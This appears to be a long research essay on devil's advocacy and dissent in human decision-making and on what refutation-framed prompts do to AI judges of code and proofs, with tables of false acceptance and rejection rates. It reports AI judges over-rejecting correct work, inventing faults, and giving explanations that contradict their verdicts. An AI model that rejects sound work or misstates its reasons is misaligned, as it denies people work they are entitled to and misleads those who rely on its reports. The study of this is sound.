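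By 2019, Fjermestad had counted 52 studies since Mason's. The laboratory experiments favour devil's advocacy, while the case studies and field studies support dialectical inquiry. Fjermestad thinks the type of participation explains part of the disagreement, since reading passively is quite different from debating actively. Leadership may also explain part of it, because managers run the process in real organisations, while most experimental groups had no manager in charge.

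However, the two bodies of evidence are not equally strong. The early field studies did not compare dialectical inquiry with other procedures, so they could show that it was workable and that executives valued it, but not that it worked better than devil's advocacy. The best-supported finding is a modest one, that an expert's plan with a critique generally leads to better decisions than the plan alone.

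### Carping and objective critics

All of these experiments treat devil's advocacy as one thing, but criticism can vary in style. Valacich and Schwenk compared two styles in a companion experiment, *Structuring conflict in individual, face-to-face, and computer-mediated group decision making* (1995). Every participant received a devil's advocate's criticism as a consultant's report on paper. For some, the report was objective and unemotional. For others, it was emotional and fault-finding, a style Valacich and Schwenk call "carping". Participants worked alone, in groups around a table or in groups linked by computer.

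Participants who read the objective report made better decisions than those who read the carping one. Carping did the most harm in groups that met face to face. With a carping critic, these groups considered the fewest alternatives and reached the poorest solutions, but needed the fewest rounds of voting to agree. Their quick agreement could have misled a manager about the quality of their decisions.

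The quick agreement and the short list of alternatives have at least two plausible explanations. The group may have dismissed a hostile report as unfair and united around an early idea, or it may have settled on something quickly to end an unpleasant discussion. Individuals and groups linked by computer considered more alternatives than face-to-face groups did, so part of the problem probably comes from meeting in person, which wouldn't affect an AI judge working alone.

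The experiment compares two styles of criticism, so it doesn't show whether a carping critic is worse than no critic. It does show that "add a devil's advocate" is an incomplete instruction. Valacich and Schwenk advise keeping the critic's questions objective in every setting. The nearest equivalent in a refutation prompt would be to ask for specific faults and why they matter, without demanding harshness. Only tests on language models can show whether they respond to tone as people do.

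### What the experiments measured

Simko criticizes research on dialectical inquiry for relying too heavily on participants' own perceptions and on ratings by outside experts. Participants' perceptions are weak evidence because people can find conflict helpful without performing any better, as the 84 MBA students showed. Students may also be rating the course or the instructor when they say how satisfied they are. Expert ratings are better, but a business case seldom has a known right answer, so the raters have to judge whether a recommendation looks sound. A group that has just spent an hour answering objections may only have learned to defend its plan more convincingly.

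Profits and predictions avoid both problems, but like the ratings, they measure only the final product. None of these measures shows how often a group rejected a good plan or kept a bad one, which are the human versions of false rejection and false acceptance.

This makes it hard to tell whether a devil's advocate helps people tell sound plans from flawed ones or only raises their threshold for accepting any plan. In an invented example, half of the expert plans are sound and score 8 out of 10, and the other half are flawed and score 3. A group that rejects its plan replaces it with one that scores 6. Without a critic, groups keep 90% of the sound plans and 80% of the flawed ones. With a critic, they keep 70% of the sound plans and 54% of the flawed ones.

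| | Keeps sound plans (H) | Keeps flawed plans (F) | d' | Average score, half of plans flawed | Average score, a quarter flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 90% | 80% | 0.44 | 5.70 | 6.75 |
| With a critic | 70% | 54% | 0.42 | 5.89 | 6.65 |

The critic has made these groups no better at telling sound plans from flawed ones, and their rate of false rejections has tripled from 10% to 30%. The average score still rises when half of the plans are flawed, so an experimenter would report that devil's advocacy improves decisions, but it falls when only a quarter are flawed. An experiment that uses a single case with one expert plan is even less informative, because the result depends on whether that plan happened to be good.

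An experiment in Schwenk (1984), *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, comes closer to measuring the threshold. Participants recommended strategies for a company, with any advice given either in writing or on videotape. Devil's advocacy reduced the influence of an expert's report on their final recommendations, but dialectical inquiry did not. Participants who read the critique also proposed more strategic alternatives than those who read the counterplan or the expert's plan alone. However, they proposed fewer ideas for particular departments, such as marketing or production, than participants who received no advice.

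Paying less attention to the expert helps when the expert is wrong but hurts when the expert is right. To find out which effect is larger, an experimenter would have to give some groups a sound plan and others a flawed one, and count how many groups abandon each kind. Prediction tasks suit this well because the experimenter knows the correct answer and can decide how far the expert's plan departs from it. Some later research on dissent also uses problems with a known best option.

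Applying even a good result from such an experiment to AI judges would require care. A management group that wrongly drops a plan can replace it with another that may be nearly as good. The discussion may also save the plan, since the people who proposed it can answer the critic and fix its real flaws. A judge that only accepts or rejects can neither replace nor repair what it judges, so a false rejection is likely to do more harm than it did in the experiments.

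## Assigned dissent compared with sincere dissent

The critics in the management experiments objected because the procedure required it, whatever they thought of the plan. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth has long argued that such critics are easy to discount because listeners know they are playing a part. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth adds that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending. Someone who disagrees sincerely and persistently makes the others consider that they may be wrong. An AI judge prompted to refute is also an assigned critic, so Nemeth's objection might apply to it too.

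The Catholic Church has tried both assigned and sincere critics, as Nemeth recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). From 1587 it had a devil's advocate argue against each candidate for sainthood. It abolished the traditional post in 1983, and later invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against her. The Church decided that his argument was irrelevant, but Nemeth suspects that it still improved the scrutiny of the evidence. A single case can't separate the effect of a critic's sincerity from that of the critic's arguments.

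### The same words from different critics

In 1998, Nemeth and three graduate students began an experiment that separated assigned dissent from sincere dissent. Four people sat at a table divided by partitions and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing among eight bands from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Nemeth knew from earlier tests that people would favour a low award, and every participant chose one below $150,000.

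Participants read scripted messages from three others. Two always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed too or argued for a high award, which was presented as a sincere opinion or as a devil's advocate role assigned by the experimenter. The arguments were identical in both cases, so any difference between the effects of sincere and assigned dissent had to come from what participants believed about the critic.

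Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original position than the sincere dissenter group did. Nemeth concludes that participants in the devil's advocate group were convincing themselves they had been right all along.

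This experiment is the main evidence that role-played criticism can backfire, but it doesn't fully support Nemeth's conclusion. It compares a devil's advocate with sincere dissent. Showing that a devil's advocate strengthens people's original view would require a comparison with no critic at all, and measurements of confidence or the final award as well as thoughts. The case also has no correct award, so the experiment can't show whether more balanced thinking led to a better decision.

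Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent*, measured the solutions people proposed to a management problem. Groups of four first discussed the problem for eight rounds, while an accomplice of the experimenters typed the same dissenting comments in every group. Some participants thought the accomplice was a sincere dissenter, and others thought she was a devil's advocate. Among those with a devil's advocate, some knew she disagreed with what she was arguing, some knew she agreed with it, and some didn't know her opinion. After the discussion, participants proposed as many solutions as they could.

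Only participants who faced the sincere dissenter proposed more solutions, and their solutions were also more creative on a measure that combined quantity and quality. None of the devil's advocates made a significant difference to the number of solutions or their creativity, not even the one known to believe her own argument. She held the same view as the sincere dissenter and typed the same words, but the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Doubt about her real opinion therefore can't explain the result. Nemeth attributes it to people thinking differently about someone's words once they know the person is acting.

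Listeners can reasonably discount an assigned critic's objections somewhat. Suppose a colleague who speaks freely objects to 60% of flawed plans and 20% of sound ones. If half of all plans are flawed, an objection from this colleague raises the chance that a plan is flawed from 50% to 75%, even before anyone examines the objection. An assigned critic objects to every plan, so the chance stays at 50% and listeners can learn only from the content of the objection. The same applies to an AI judge that finds something wrong with everything.

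### Looking for evidence on both sides

Groups that have settled on a favourite option tend to look for information that supports it, which is known as confirmation bias. In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) tested whether sincere dissent and assigned dissent reduce this bias. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all the members favoured the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate.

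In *Confirmation Bias in Group Information Seeking and Its Implications for Decision Making*, Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) summarise their research as showing that real disagreement and an assigned devil's advocate both reduce confirmation bias, but the devil's advocate reduces it less. This fits poorly with the idea that role-played criticism usually makes people hold their views more firmly.

Dissent seems to work partly by lowering members' confidence, perhaps because people who are less sure of their choice are more willing to look for facts against it. A simpler reason may also be that a member who favours another option will want information that supports it, which makes the group's search more balanced even if nobody has become more open-minded.

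The two kinds of dissent may also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The Effects of Authentic and Contrived Dissent on Escalation of Commitment*, had groups of three divide money between two alternatives over a series of decisions, to see whether they would keep backing a losing one. Groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate were less prone to do so. Perhaps the formal role helped the member who really disagreed to be heard.

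### When each member holds part of the answer

Reaching the right answer matters more than searching more evenly, and hidden-profile experiments test directly whether groups reach it. In these experiments, all members of a group know some of the same facts, which point to a worse option, and each member also knows a few facts that nobody else does. The group can find the best option only by combining these unshared facts.

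Groups often miss the best option when the relevant facts are split among their members. Stasser and Titus, who introduced the hidden-profile method in 1985, found that 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but only 18% did when the facts were split. They had expected disagreement to help, but it did not. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) suggested that the experiment's design might explain this. Stasser and Titus had tried to create disagreement by giving members different facts, but this produced the intended mix of opinions in at most 15 of 57 groups.

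Schulz-Hardt and colleagues therefore asked people for their opinions before forming the groups. The participants were students, who had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good points and six bad ones. But each participant got an information sheet with only some of these points. On the sheets, the best candidate had three good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good points and only two bad ones. When the researchers tried out the materials, 87% of people with all the facts picked the best candidate, compared with 11% of people with a partial sheet.

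The main experiment had 135 groups of three.

| Before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All members favoured the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and none favoured the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one favoured the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| All members had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the available facts, while groups that agreed talked for about 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. In one group that agreed, the members announced their preferences, saw that they matched and stopped without exchanging any facts. But groups with three different favourites did no better than those with a single dissenter.

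The 26% is close to chance, since a group that picked one of the four candidates at random would be right 25% of the time. The groups were probably not guessing, because those that discussed the best candidate more were more likely to choose that candidate, and groups seldom adopt an option that no member favoured at the start. Still, groups whose members disagreed but were all wrong chose the best candidate only about as often as chance would predict. Having a member who favoured the best candidate made a much larger difference, even though that member had no more facts than the others and could not prove the case alone. Such members may have been better than average at the task, since the experimenters could not randomly assign opinions.

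The extra facts that dissent brings out probably matter more than the disagreement itself. Nicholson and colleagues cite a review of 25 years of hidden-profile research, which found that groups that pooled more of their unique information made better decisions (a correlation of 0.56). More discussion alone is not enough, since groups in several experiments mentioned by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues discussed more without making better decisions.

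These hidden-profile experiments have a known right answer, which most of the management experiments lacked. But the group's first favourite is nearly always wrong, so a procedure that makes people abandon their favourite can hardly do any harm. The experiments therefore can't show how often dissent would lead a group to abandon a good choice. Testing a new judge prompt only on wrong work would have the same limitation.

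The 2006 experiment also had no devil's advocate. It shows that sincere disagreement helps, not that assigned disagreement fails.

### An assigned critic who helped

Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering Hidden Profiles*, tested a devil's advocate on a hidden profile, a murder mystery devised by Stasser that a group can solve by combining its members' clues. Groups in which one member played devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the mystery freely. The groups with a devil's advocate also had more personal friction, which could make a decision harder to carry out, so Waddell and colleagues recommend the technique only for teams already used to constructive criticism. They warn that the benefit may shrink when the clues are harder to combine.

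This result is compatible with Nemeth's because Waddell and colleagues compared the devil's advocate with free discussion, not with a sincere dissenter. An assigned critic could be better than none but worse than a sincere one.

The critics also had different jobs. Nemeth's devil's advocate argued for a fixed position from a script and could not respond to anyone. Roberto (2012) writes in *Devil's Advocates* that the advocates in the murder mystery were told to question assumptions, probe the group's reasoning and encourage people to think differently. A question such as "what else do we know about this suspect?" can bring out a clue even if everyone knows the asker is playing a part. This might explain why the role worked, but the experimenters did not observe what the advocates did. Roberto says that in his other research, devil's advocates were more effective when they got people to explore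 new options than when they only criticized existing ideas.

### One person considering the opposite

An AI judge usually works alone, so the closest human parallel is an experiment on individuals. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, proposed that several biases all arise because people fail to think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. If so, telling people to be fair should do little, because they already think they are being fair, whereas telling them to consider the opposite gives them something specific to do.

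Lord and colleagues tested ways to reduce bias in two experiments with 150 participants in total. One examined how people judge new evidence on social issues, where they tend to be less critical of findings they like. The other examined how people test an impression of someone's personality, where they tend to look for signs that the impression is right. In both experiments, the researchers told some participants to consider the opposite and gave others materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. Both methods reduced bias more than telling participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

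This is encouraging for refutation framing, since "be rigorous" resembles the instruction to be fair, and "look for a counterexample" resembles the instruction to consider the opposite. But considering the opposite pushes a believer towards doubt and a doubter towards belief, whereas a refutation prompt pushes every judge towards rejection. That may help a judge that approves too much, but not one that already rejects too much, as GPT-6 Astra did with finished code. A prompt closer to "consider the opposite" would ask the judge for a provisional verdict and then for the best case against it, whether the verdict was to approve or reject.

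Researchers disagree about why considering the opposite works. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) studied anchoring, the tendency to keep an estimate too close to a number one has just seen. They found that the number influenced experts less if they first listed arguments against it. They argued that the list brought contrary knowledge to mind, which would improve judgment. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two other explanations, in which people may split the difference between two possibilities or become less certain and move toward the middle of the scale. Either effect would raise a lenient AI judge's threshold for approval without improving its judgment.

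The effect can also be small. In *The Power of Past Performance in Multidimensional Supplier Evaluation and Supplier Selection* (2024), participants rated a supplier after seeing a high anchor. Those who considered the opposite gave an average cost rating of 5.75 instead of 6.21 and put the likelihood of using the supplier again at 68% instead of 74%. Their ratings for service did not clearly change. The two differences that the experimenters counted as significant pass the usual 5% threshold only on a one-sided test.

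Another possibility is that people told to look for contrary evidence simply comply, without thinking differently. *What Happened and What Proves You Wrong?* (2026) addresses this worry in an experiment on police investigations. Some participants were asked to concentrate on the evidence and others on what could prove a theory of the case wrong, and both groups then proposed investigative steps. Participants who were only asked to concentrate on the evidence also proposed more steps that could disprove a theory, which compliance alone does not easily explain. However, the people who classified the answers often disagreed. The worry is greater for language models, because developers train them to follow instructions. A model asked for objections will produce some, so a long list is not evidence that it looked carefully.

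Nemeth also thinks that one person can come close to sincere dissent by spending several days writing pages about why their own decision is wrong, then answering questions about what they wrote. This method, which Nemeth described to Behavioral Scientist, is far more demanding than ten minutes of playing devil's advocate. It suggests that effort could partly make up for the lack of a real opponent, but this is Nemeth's opinion, not an experimental result.

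### Which mechanisms could carry over to a model

None of these experiments involved a language model, so any account of what carries over is an argument and not a finding.

The search for contrary evidence has the clearest counterpart in a language model. What a model has already written affects what it writes next, so if a judge first lists ways the work could fail, that list can affect its verdict. But a judge that lacks the relevant knowledge may fill the list with invented faults.

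AI judges can also bring in unshared information, but only if one has facts that the others lack. Three copies of the same model that read the same patch have the same facts, though they may notice different things. It would be closer to the hidden profile to give one judge the test results, another the specification and a third the program's history, and then combine their reports. A judge that runs a new test goes further, because it adds a fact that no one had before.

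Sincere dissent may have a counterpart in AI judges too, even if a model has no convictions. A sincere objection is informative because the critic would have agreed if the plan had looked sound. Unlike a judge told to object, a judge that solves the problem itself and finds a different answer, as in the method Lin and colleagues tested, would also have agreed if the two answers had matched.

Social discomfort probably doesn't carry over to a judge that works alone, because it has no colleagues to embarrass and no unpleasant meeting to end. Distrust of a role-player doesn't arise either, because the judge writes the objections itself. Distrust could return if a second model weighs the objections, especially if the prompt reveals that the critic had to object. Shapira and colleagues found that models followed a claim more often when it seemed to come from a credible source, so the critic's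 label could well affect the second model's verdict.

That distrust would have some benefit, because people who discount a devil's advocate keep some sound plans that the critic attacked, though they also miss some real faults. When a single model both writes the objections and gives the verdict, nobody else is there to discount them. Nemeth worries that an assigned critic has too little influence, but an AI judge told to refute could have too much and reject good work because of its own weak objections.

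Nemeth's design would work well for studying the two-model version. A researcher could attach the same objections to both correct and wrong work, labeling them as coming from either an assigned critic or an independent reviewer. If the "assigned" label made the second model accept more of both kinds of work, it would only have lowered the model's threshold for approval. If the model dismissed more of the unfounded objections and still acted on the sound ones, knowing the critic's role would have improved its judgment.

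## What changes when the prompt asks for a refutation

An AI judge told to refute a piece of work is assigned to criticize it and also gives the verdict. The instruction usually combines several changes to an ordinary review prompt, which may have different effects. These changes can be illustrated with a short faulty function that should return the median of a list of numbers, the middle value when the numbers are in order.

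```python
def median(values):
    """Return the median of a non-empty list of numbers."""
    ordered = sorted(values)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

The function works when the list has an odd number of values. With an even number, the median is the average of the two middle values, but the function returns the second of them. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, it returns 3 instead of 2.5.

A developer could ask a judge about this function in either of these ways.

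| Part of the prompt | Review framing | Refutation framing |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption | "Decide whether this function does what its description says." | "Assume that this function is wrong, and try to show it." |
| Tone | "You are a helpful code reviewer." | "You are a highly sceptical code reviewer who takes nothing on trust." |
| Counterexample | Not requested | "Give an input that the description allows, the output it requires and the output the function returns." |
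| Reasons and fix | Not requested | "Explain the cause and correct the code." |
| Verdict | "Answer ACCEPT or REJECT." | "Answer REJECT if you found such an input and ACCEPT if you did not." |

### What each part could do

The presumption of fault and the sceptical tone are the same for every function, so they give the judge no information about the one being judged. The judge can follow both instructions by demanding more of all work, which raises its threshold without improving its skill. The instructions could still improve its skill if they made it look harder, for example by trying a list of even length that it would otherwise have skipped. But Vaugrante and Hagendorff varied how much reasoning their judges did and found no effect on accuracy or leniency, though those judges could see the correct answers and had little to search for.

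Asking for a counterexample is more likely to raise d', because only a faulty function has one. A judge that tries 1, 2, 3, 4 will find the fault. If the developer then corrects the function, a careful judge will find no counterexample and accept it.

How well a refutation prompt works depends on the judge working out the outputs correctly. Suppose a judge finds a real counterexample for 80% of faulty functions and reports a false one for 10% of correct functions. It then accepts 20% of the faulty functions and 90% of the correct ones, which gives a d' of about 2.1. If the judge traces code badly and reports false counterexamples for 60% of correct functions, d' falls to about 0.6, even though it catches just as many faulty functions.

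A demand for reasons is easier to satisfy, since a judge can find a reason to reject almost anything. For example, it might object that a function crashes on an empty list, which is true and sounds serious, even though the description rules out empty lists. A demand for a fix has the same weakness. Since a fix makes sense only if something is broken, asking for one may also lead the judge to presume a fault even when the prompt doesn't tell it to.

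The last row lets the judge accept the work. Without it, a judge that assumes an error and has to find one may come up with an objection even when the function is correct.

### Looking for violations instead of compliance

A clean test would give the same judges the same correct and wrong work, change one part of the prompt at a time, and report how often the judges approve wrong work and how often they reject correct work. Few experiments come close to this.

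Rewording a prompt can change a judge's verdict even when the meaning stays the same. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 judges pairs of instructions that asked for the same thing in different words, such as whether a statement was "factually correct" or "accurate". On all four tasks, judges gave the same verdict less often across two wordings than when they saw the same wording twice. A difference between one review prompt and one refutation prompt could therefore come from the wording rather than the request to refute, so a comparison needs several versions of each.

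A "yes" to "is this correct?" means the opposite of a "yes" to "is this wrong?" Bellibatlu and colleagues had to withdraw an earlier version of their benchmark, partly because one template reversed the meaning of the answers and made every judge look less consistent than it was. Asking for "accept" or "reject" under both framings avoids this problem.

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the closest comparisons. Eight models judged 435 pieces of C and C++ code with a security vulnerability and 435 safe counterparts. One prompt asked the model to "verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines", and the other asked it to "identify potential violations". Both prompts used the same code and answer format.

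All eight models became stricter when asked to look for violations. On average, false acceptances fell by 19.6 percentage points and false rejections rose by 18.3 points. Qwen3 Coder Next is the clearest example. Under the compliance prompt, it accepted 55% of the vulnerable code and 56% of the safe code. Under the violation prompt, it accepted 24% and 25%. Its ability to distinguish vulnerable from safe code (d') was about 0.02 under both prompts, while its bias toward rejection (c) rose from −0.13 to 0.68.

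A third, neutral prompt asked whether the code was safe or vulnerable. Compared with the neutral prompt, the violation prompt increased false rejections by more than it reduced false acceptances in seven of the eight models. The exception was Llama 3.3, which had a net gain of only 1.2 points. Shahriar and colleagues compare the effect to a volume knob that controls how readily a model calls code vulnerable.

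In tests on Java and Python code, the violation prompt also reduced false acceptances, by an average of about 17 points for Java and 12 for Python. These tests used only vulnerable examples, so they could not measure false rejections.

Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about refutation framing. The judges could hardly tell vulnerable code from safe code under any prompt, so they had little skill that a prompt could improve or damage. They also had to answer without showing their reasoning and could explain the verdict in at most ten words. That left no room to build a counterexample, so the experiment mainly tested looking for faults without having to prove them. Shahriar and colleagues also acknowledge that checking compliance and finding violations are not logically the same task, so some change in the verdicts may be reasonable.

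A second pair of prompts varied the stated stakes. Warning the models that a missed vulnerability could cause a security breach barely changed detection, on average, from the neutral prompt. Telling them that correctly identifying safe code keeps development running smoothly reduced detection by 25 points. A developer with a lenient judge may therefore want to check the existing prompt for reassuring sentences before adding a warning.

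*FramingQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions with built-in assumptions, proposes that framing effects may occur because a model accepts a false assumption in the question and reasons from it, rather than because it wants to please anyone. "Find the error" makes a false assumption when the work is correct. If this explanation holds for judges, telling the judge that the work may well be correct might solve the problem, but telling it that nobody will mind an approval wouldn't.

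### Strict and sceptical judges

*SLMJury* tests tone more directly, by giving small judges a strict, lenient or other persona and holding everything else constant. The strict persona changed the accuracy of the two strongest judges, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, by at most a quarter of a percentage point. It lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by more than five points when that model reasoned at length, a milder version of the collapse in Phi-4-mini.

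Both the strict and the lenient persona helped Qwen3-4B when it gave quick verdicts. The strict persona raised its accuracy from 87.6% to 89.0%, and the lenient one raised it to 89.7%. Since opposite instructions both improved accuracy, strictness can't be the reason. Perhaps any extra description of the job helped this model. A developer who had tried only the strict persona would probably have attributed the improvement to strictness.

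All these judges were given the correct answer, so a capable judge had little to be sceptical about. The prompt's tone may matter more when the judge has to decide for itself what is correct.

Judges can follow an instruction to be more or less strict. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), four judges decided whether material was safe, first under a strict rubric and then under a lenient one. Depending on the judge, between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts changed, and at least 99% of those changes were from unsafe to safe. These changes are not necessarily mistakes, since the rubric had changed what counted as safe. A sceptical persona, by contrast, leaves the standard the same, so a judge told that it "takes nothing on trust" is wrong if that makes it reject a correct median function.

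Some judges are too strict even without a prompt to refute. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, asked models whether claims about cause and effect were valid. On the simplest level of the test, Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 96% of the invalid claims but accepted only 40% of the valid ones, which gives a d' of about 1.5 and a c of about 1.0. In one case, it denied that striking a match had caused the match to light, because oxygen and the chemicals in the match head were also necessary. GPT-4 Turbo judged every claim on this level correctly. A sceptical prompt would be a poor choice for Haiku and unnecessary for GPT-4 Turbo, at least on these claims.

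Chang's method for correcting such judgments includes a sceptical persona. A model first gives an answer and its reasoning, and a separate checker tests whether the answer follows from the reasoning. If the answer does not follow, the model tries again as a "highly skeptical, rigorous reasoner" who must ignore the user's hints. Chang warns that too strong a tone can cause "paranoid over-refusal", while too weak a tone leaves the model open to suggestion.

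The warning is plausible, but Chang did not measure the persona's effect. The second attempt also had to follow a more detailed format and took account of the checker's criticism, so any of these could explain a change in the answer. Haiku's high rate of false rejection occurred without the sceptical persona.

Chang measured what happens when a prompt casts doubt on the judge's own verdict. After the models said whether an argument was valid or flawed, a follow-up message told them that their answer might not be accurate and asked them to rethink it. They got this message whether they were right or wrong.

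| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 87.2% | 100% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 84.5% | 64.9% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.0% | 61.5% | 33.3% | 37.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.7% | 27.3% | 100% | 75.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.6% | 20.7% | 5.4% | 75.8% |

GPT-5.2 corrected two-thirds of its wrong answers and abandoned only an eighth of its right ones, but its accuracy fell because it had started with far more right answers than wrong ones. Only GPT-3.5, which started with the most mistakes, became more accurate.

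Many of the reversals turned a correct rejection of a flawed argument into an approval, so prompting general doubt doesn't always make a judge stricter. The effect depends on what the judge is told to doubt. The follow-up message also gave the models nothing specific to look for. A prompt modelled on "consider the opposite" might work better, but Chang's results are a reason to test it on judges that are usually right.

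### Asking for reasons and a fix

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* gives more detailed evidence on asking for reasons and fixes. Haolin Jin and Huaming Chen had five models judge programs for more than 700 tasks. The tasks came from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems, and from QuixBugs, a smaller set of algorithms with known bugs. Each task had a correct program and a buggy one, for over 1,400 programs in total. The models saw the requirement and the code but could not run anything.

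Jin and Chen compared three prompts. The first asked only whether the code met the requirement, yes or no. The second also asked for a brief explanation. The third asked the judge to explain any "no" and then correct the code. None of them told the judge to assume a fault or to look for a counterexample, so the results are only indirect evidence about refutation framing.

GPT-4o's verdicts changed the most. On MBPP, asking for an explanation cut its false acceptances from 3.7% to zero but raised its false rejections from 35.9% to 74.1%. It stopped accepting 19 buggy programs and began rejecting about 196 additional correct ones. When the prompt also asked for a fix, false rejections reached 87.9%.

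It is hard to say whether GPT-4o's skill also changed, because d' depends on a correction when a judge accepts no wrong work. With the standard correction, d' rises from about 2.1 to 2.5 when the prompt asks for an explanation, but a single false acceptance would have brought the 2.5 back down to 2.1. The rise in c, from about 0.7 to 1.9, is much too large to depend on one program.

The other models give a clearer picture, because they continued to accept some buggy programs.

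| Judge and benchmark | Prompt | False acceptances | False rejections | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, MBPP | Yes or no | 6.6% | 58.5% | 1.29 | 0.86 |
| | Explain and fix | 5.4% | 62.3% | 1.29 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, QuixBugs | Yes or no | 5.0% | 40.0% | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| | Explain and fix | 2.5% | 50.0% | 1.96 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, HumanEval | Yes or no | 8.5% | 25.6% | 2.03 | 0.36 |
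| | Explain and fix | 5.5% | 34.1% | 2.01 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | Yes or no | 17.1% | 57.3% | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| | Explain | 6.7% | 86.6% | 0.39 | 1.30 |

Claude and Gemini became stricter with almost no change in skill. Claude's fall from 5% to 2.5% on QuixBugs is a difference of one program, since that benchmark has only 40 buggy ones. The MBPP result is in the same direction and uses more than 500 pairs of programs.

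Llama 3.1 8B became a worse judge. Its false acceptances on HumanEval fell by more than half, but its ability to tell correct programs from buggy ones, measured by d', also fell by about half. On QuixBugs, when asked for a fix, it accepted 30% of the buggy programs and 22.5% of the correct ones. With so few programs, that difference may be chance, but the results show no sign of the careful reading that the longer prompt was supposed to encourage.

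More demanding prompts did not make every judge stricter. When Mistral Small 3.1 had to explain its verdicts on HumanEval, its false acceptances rose from 6.7% to 14.6% and its false rejections fell from 35.9% to 31.1%.

The prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so a judge that answered in that order could not have used its written explanation to reach the verdict. The request alone seems to have changed the verdict. Perhaps a prompt that discusses faults and fixes suggests to the model that there is something to fix.

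GPT-4o sometimes rejected a program and then explained why the program was correct. Jin and Chen used another AI evaluation to compare verdicts with explanations and found 61 outright contradictions in GPT-4o's answers, 93% of them of this kind. In most of Gemini's contradictions, it approved a program and then listed its faults. If the prompt asked for the analysis before the verdict, the judge could at least use the analysis to reach its verdict.

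### Reasons for rejecting correct code

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that judges gave for rejecting correct programs by their main complaint. In nearly half (48.2%), the judge claimed that the algorithm was wrong or had left out a step, often without giving an example that anyone could check. In another 14.1%, the judge added a requirement that was not in the task, as it would if it rejected the median function for crashing on an empty list.

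In 13.2% of cases the judge reported a boundary error that did not exist, such as a loop that supposedly stopped one step too early, and in 11.7% it misread the requirement. It rarely complained about speed, style or rounding. Most false rejections therefore came from mistaken claims about what the code did or was supposed to do, and asking the judge to ignore minor matters would not have prevented them.

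Asking for a counterexample should make many of these claims harder to sustain. A judge asked for an explanation can simply say "the logic is wrong," but a counterexample needs an input and an output that someone can compare with the requirement. Jin and Chen recommend asking for a counterexample and the part of the requirement that the code violates, but they did not test such a prompt. The remedy they tested checks the judge's objection after the judge has made it, by running the proposed fix alongside the original program.

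A judge can also reject a buggy program for the wrong reason. When the judges correctly rejected a program, they described the symptom correctly more than 90% of the time, usually by saying that the output would be wrong. But they identified the type of bug in only 38 to 75% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark.

Some of these mismatches are less serious than they sound. In one program that counts digits, a loop stopped when the remaining number was 12 instead of continuing to zero. The judge called this missing logic, while the benchmark classified it as a wrong value. Either description would help a programmer find the bug. But if the judge names a bug that isn't there, its correct verdict may be luck. Shahriar and colleagues found this when another change to the prompt led GPT-5.2 to reject nine vulnerable pieces of code it had previously accepted. It identified the real vulnerability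 in only two, and in five its explanation was clearly wrong.

If researchers testing refutation prompts count every rejection of buggy code as a success, they will include rejections based on invented faults. Requiring the objection to match the actual fault would separate better detection from a greater tendency to reject code.

The models in this comparison are also old by the standards of late 2026. Newer ones are better at tracing code, so they may raise fewer false objections when asked for reasons. The labels are another possible source of error. A short task description can have more than one reasonable reading, and a judge that uses a different reading from the benchmark's will appear to have rejected correct code. This could explain part of the high false rejection rate on every prompt, but it does not easily explain why GPT-4o's rate doubled when the prompt asked for an explanation,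 since the tasks and programs were the same.

### Prompts designed to find errors

Prompts for checking mathematical proofs come closer to refutation framing. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) describes a search for prompts that help small models detect errors in proofs. The resulting prompts detected errors well but also rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs, too many for any one of them to work as a general judge. The paper also describes a second search, for a combination of prompts that would keep most of the error detection while rejecting fewer correct proofs.

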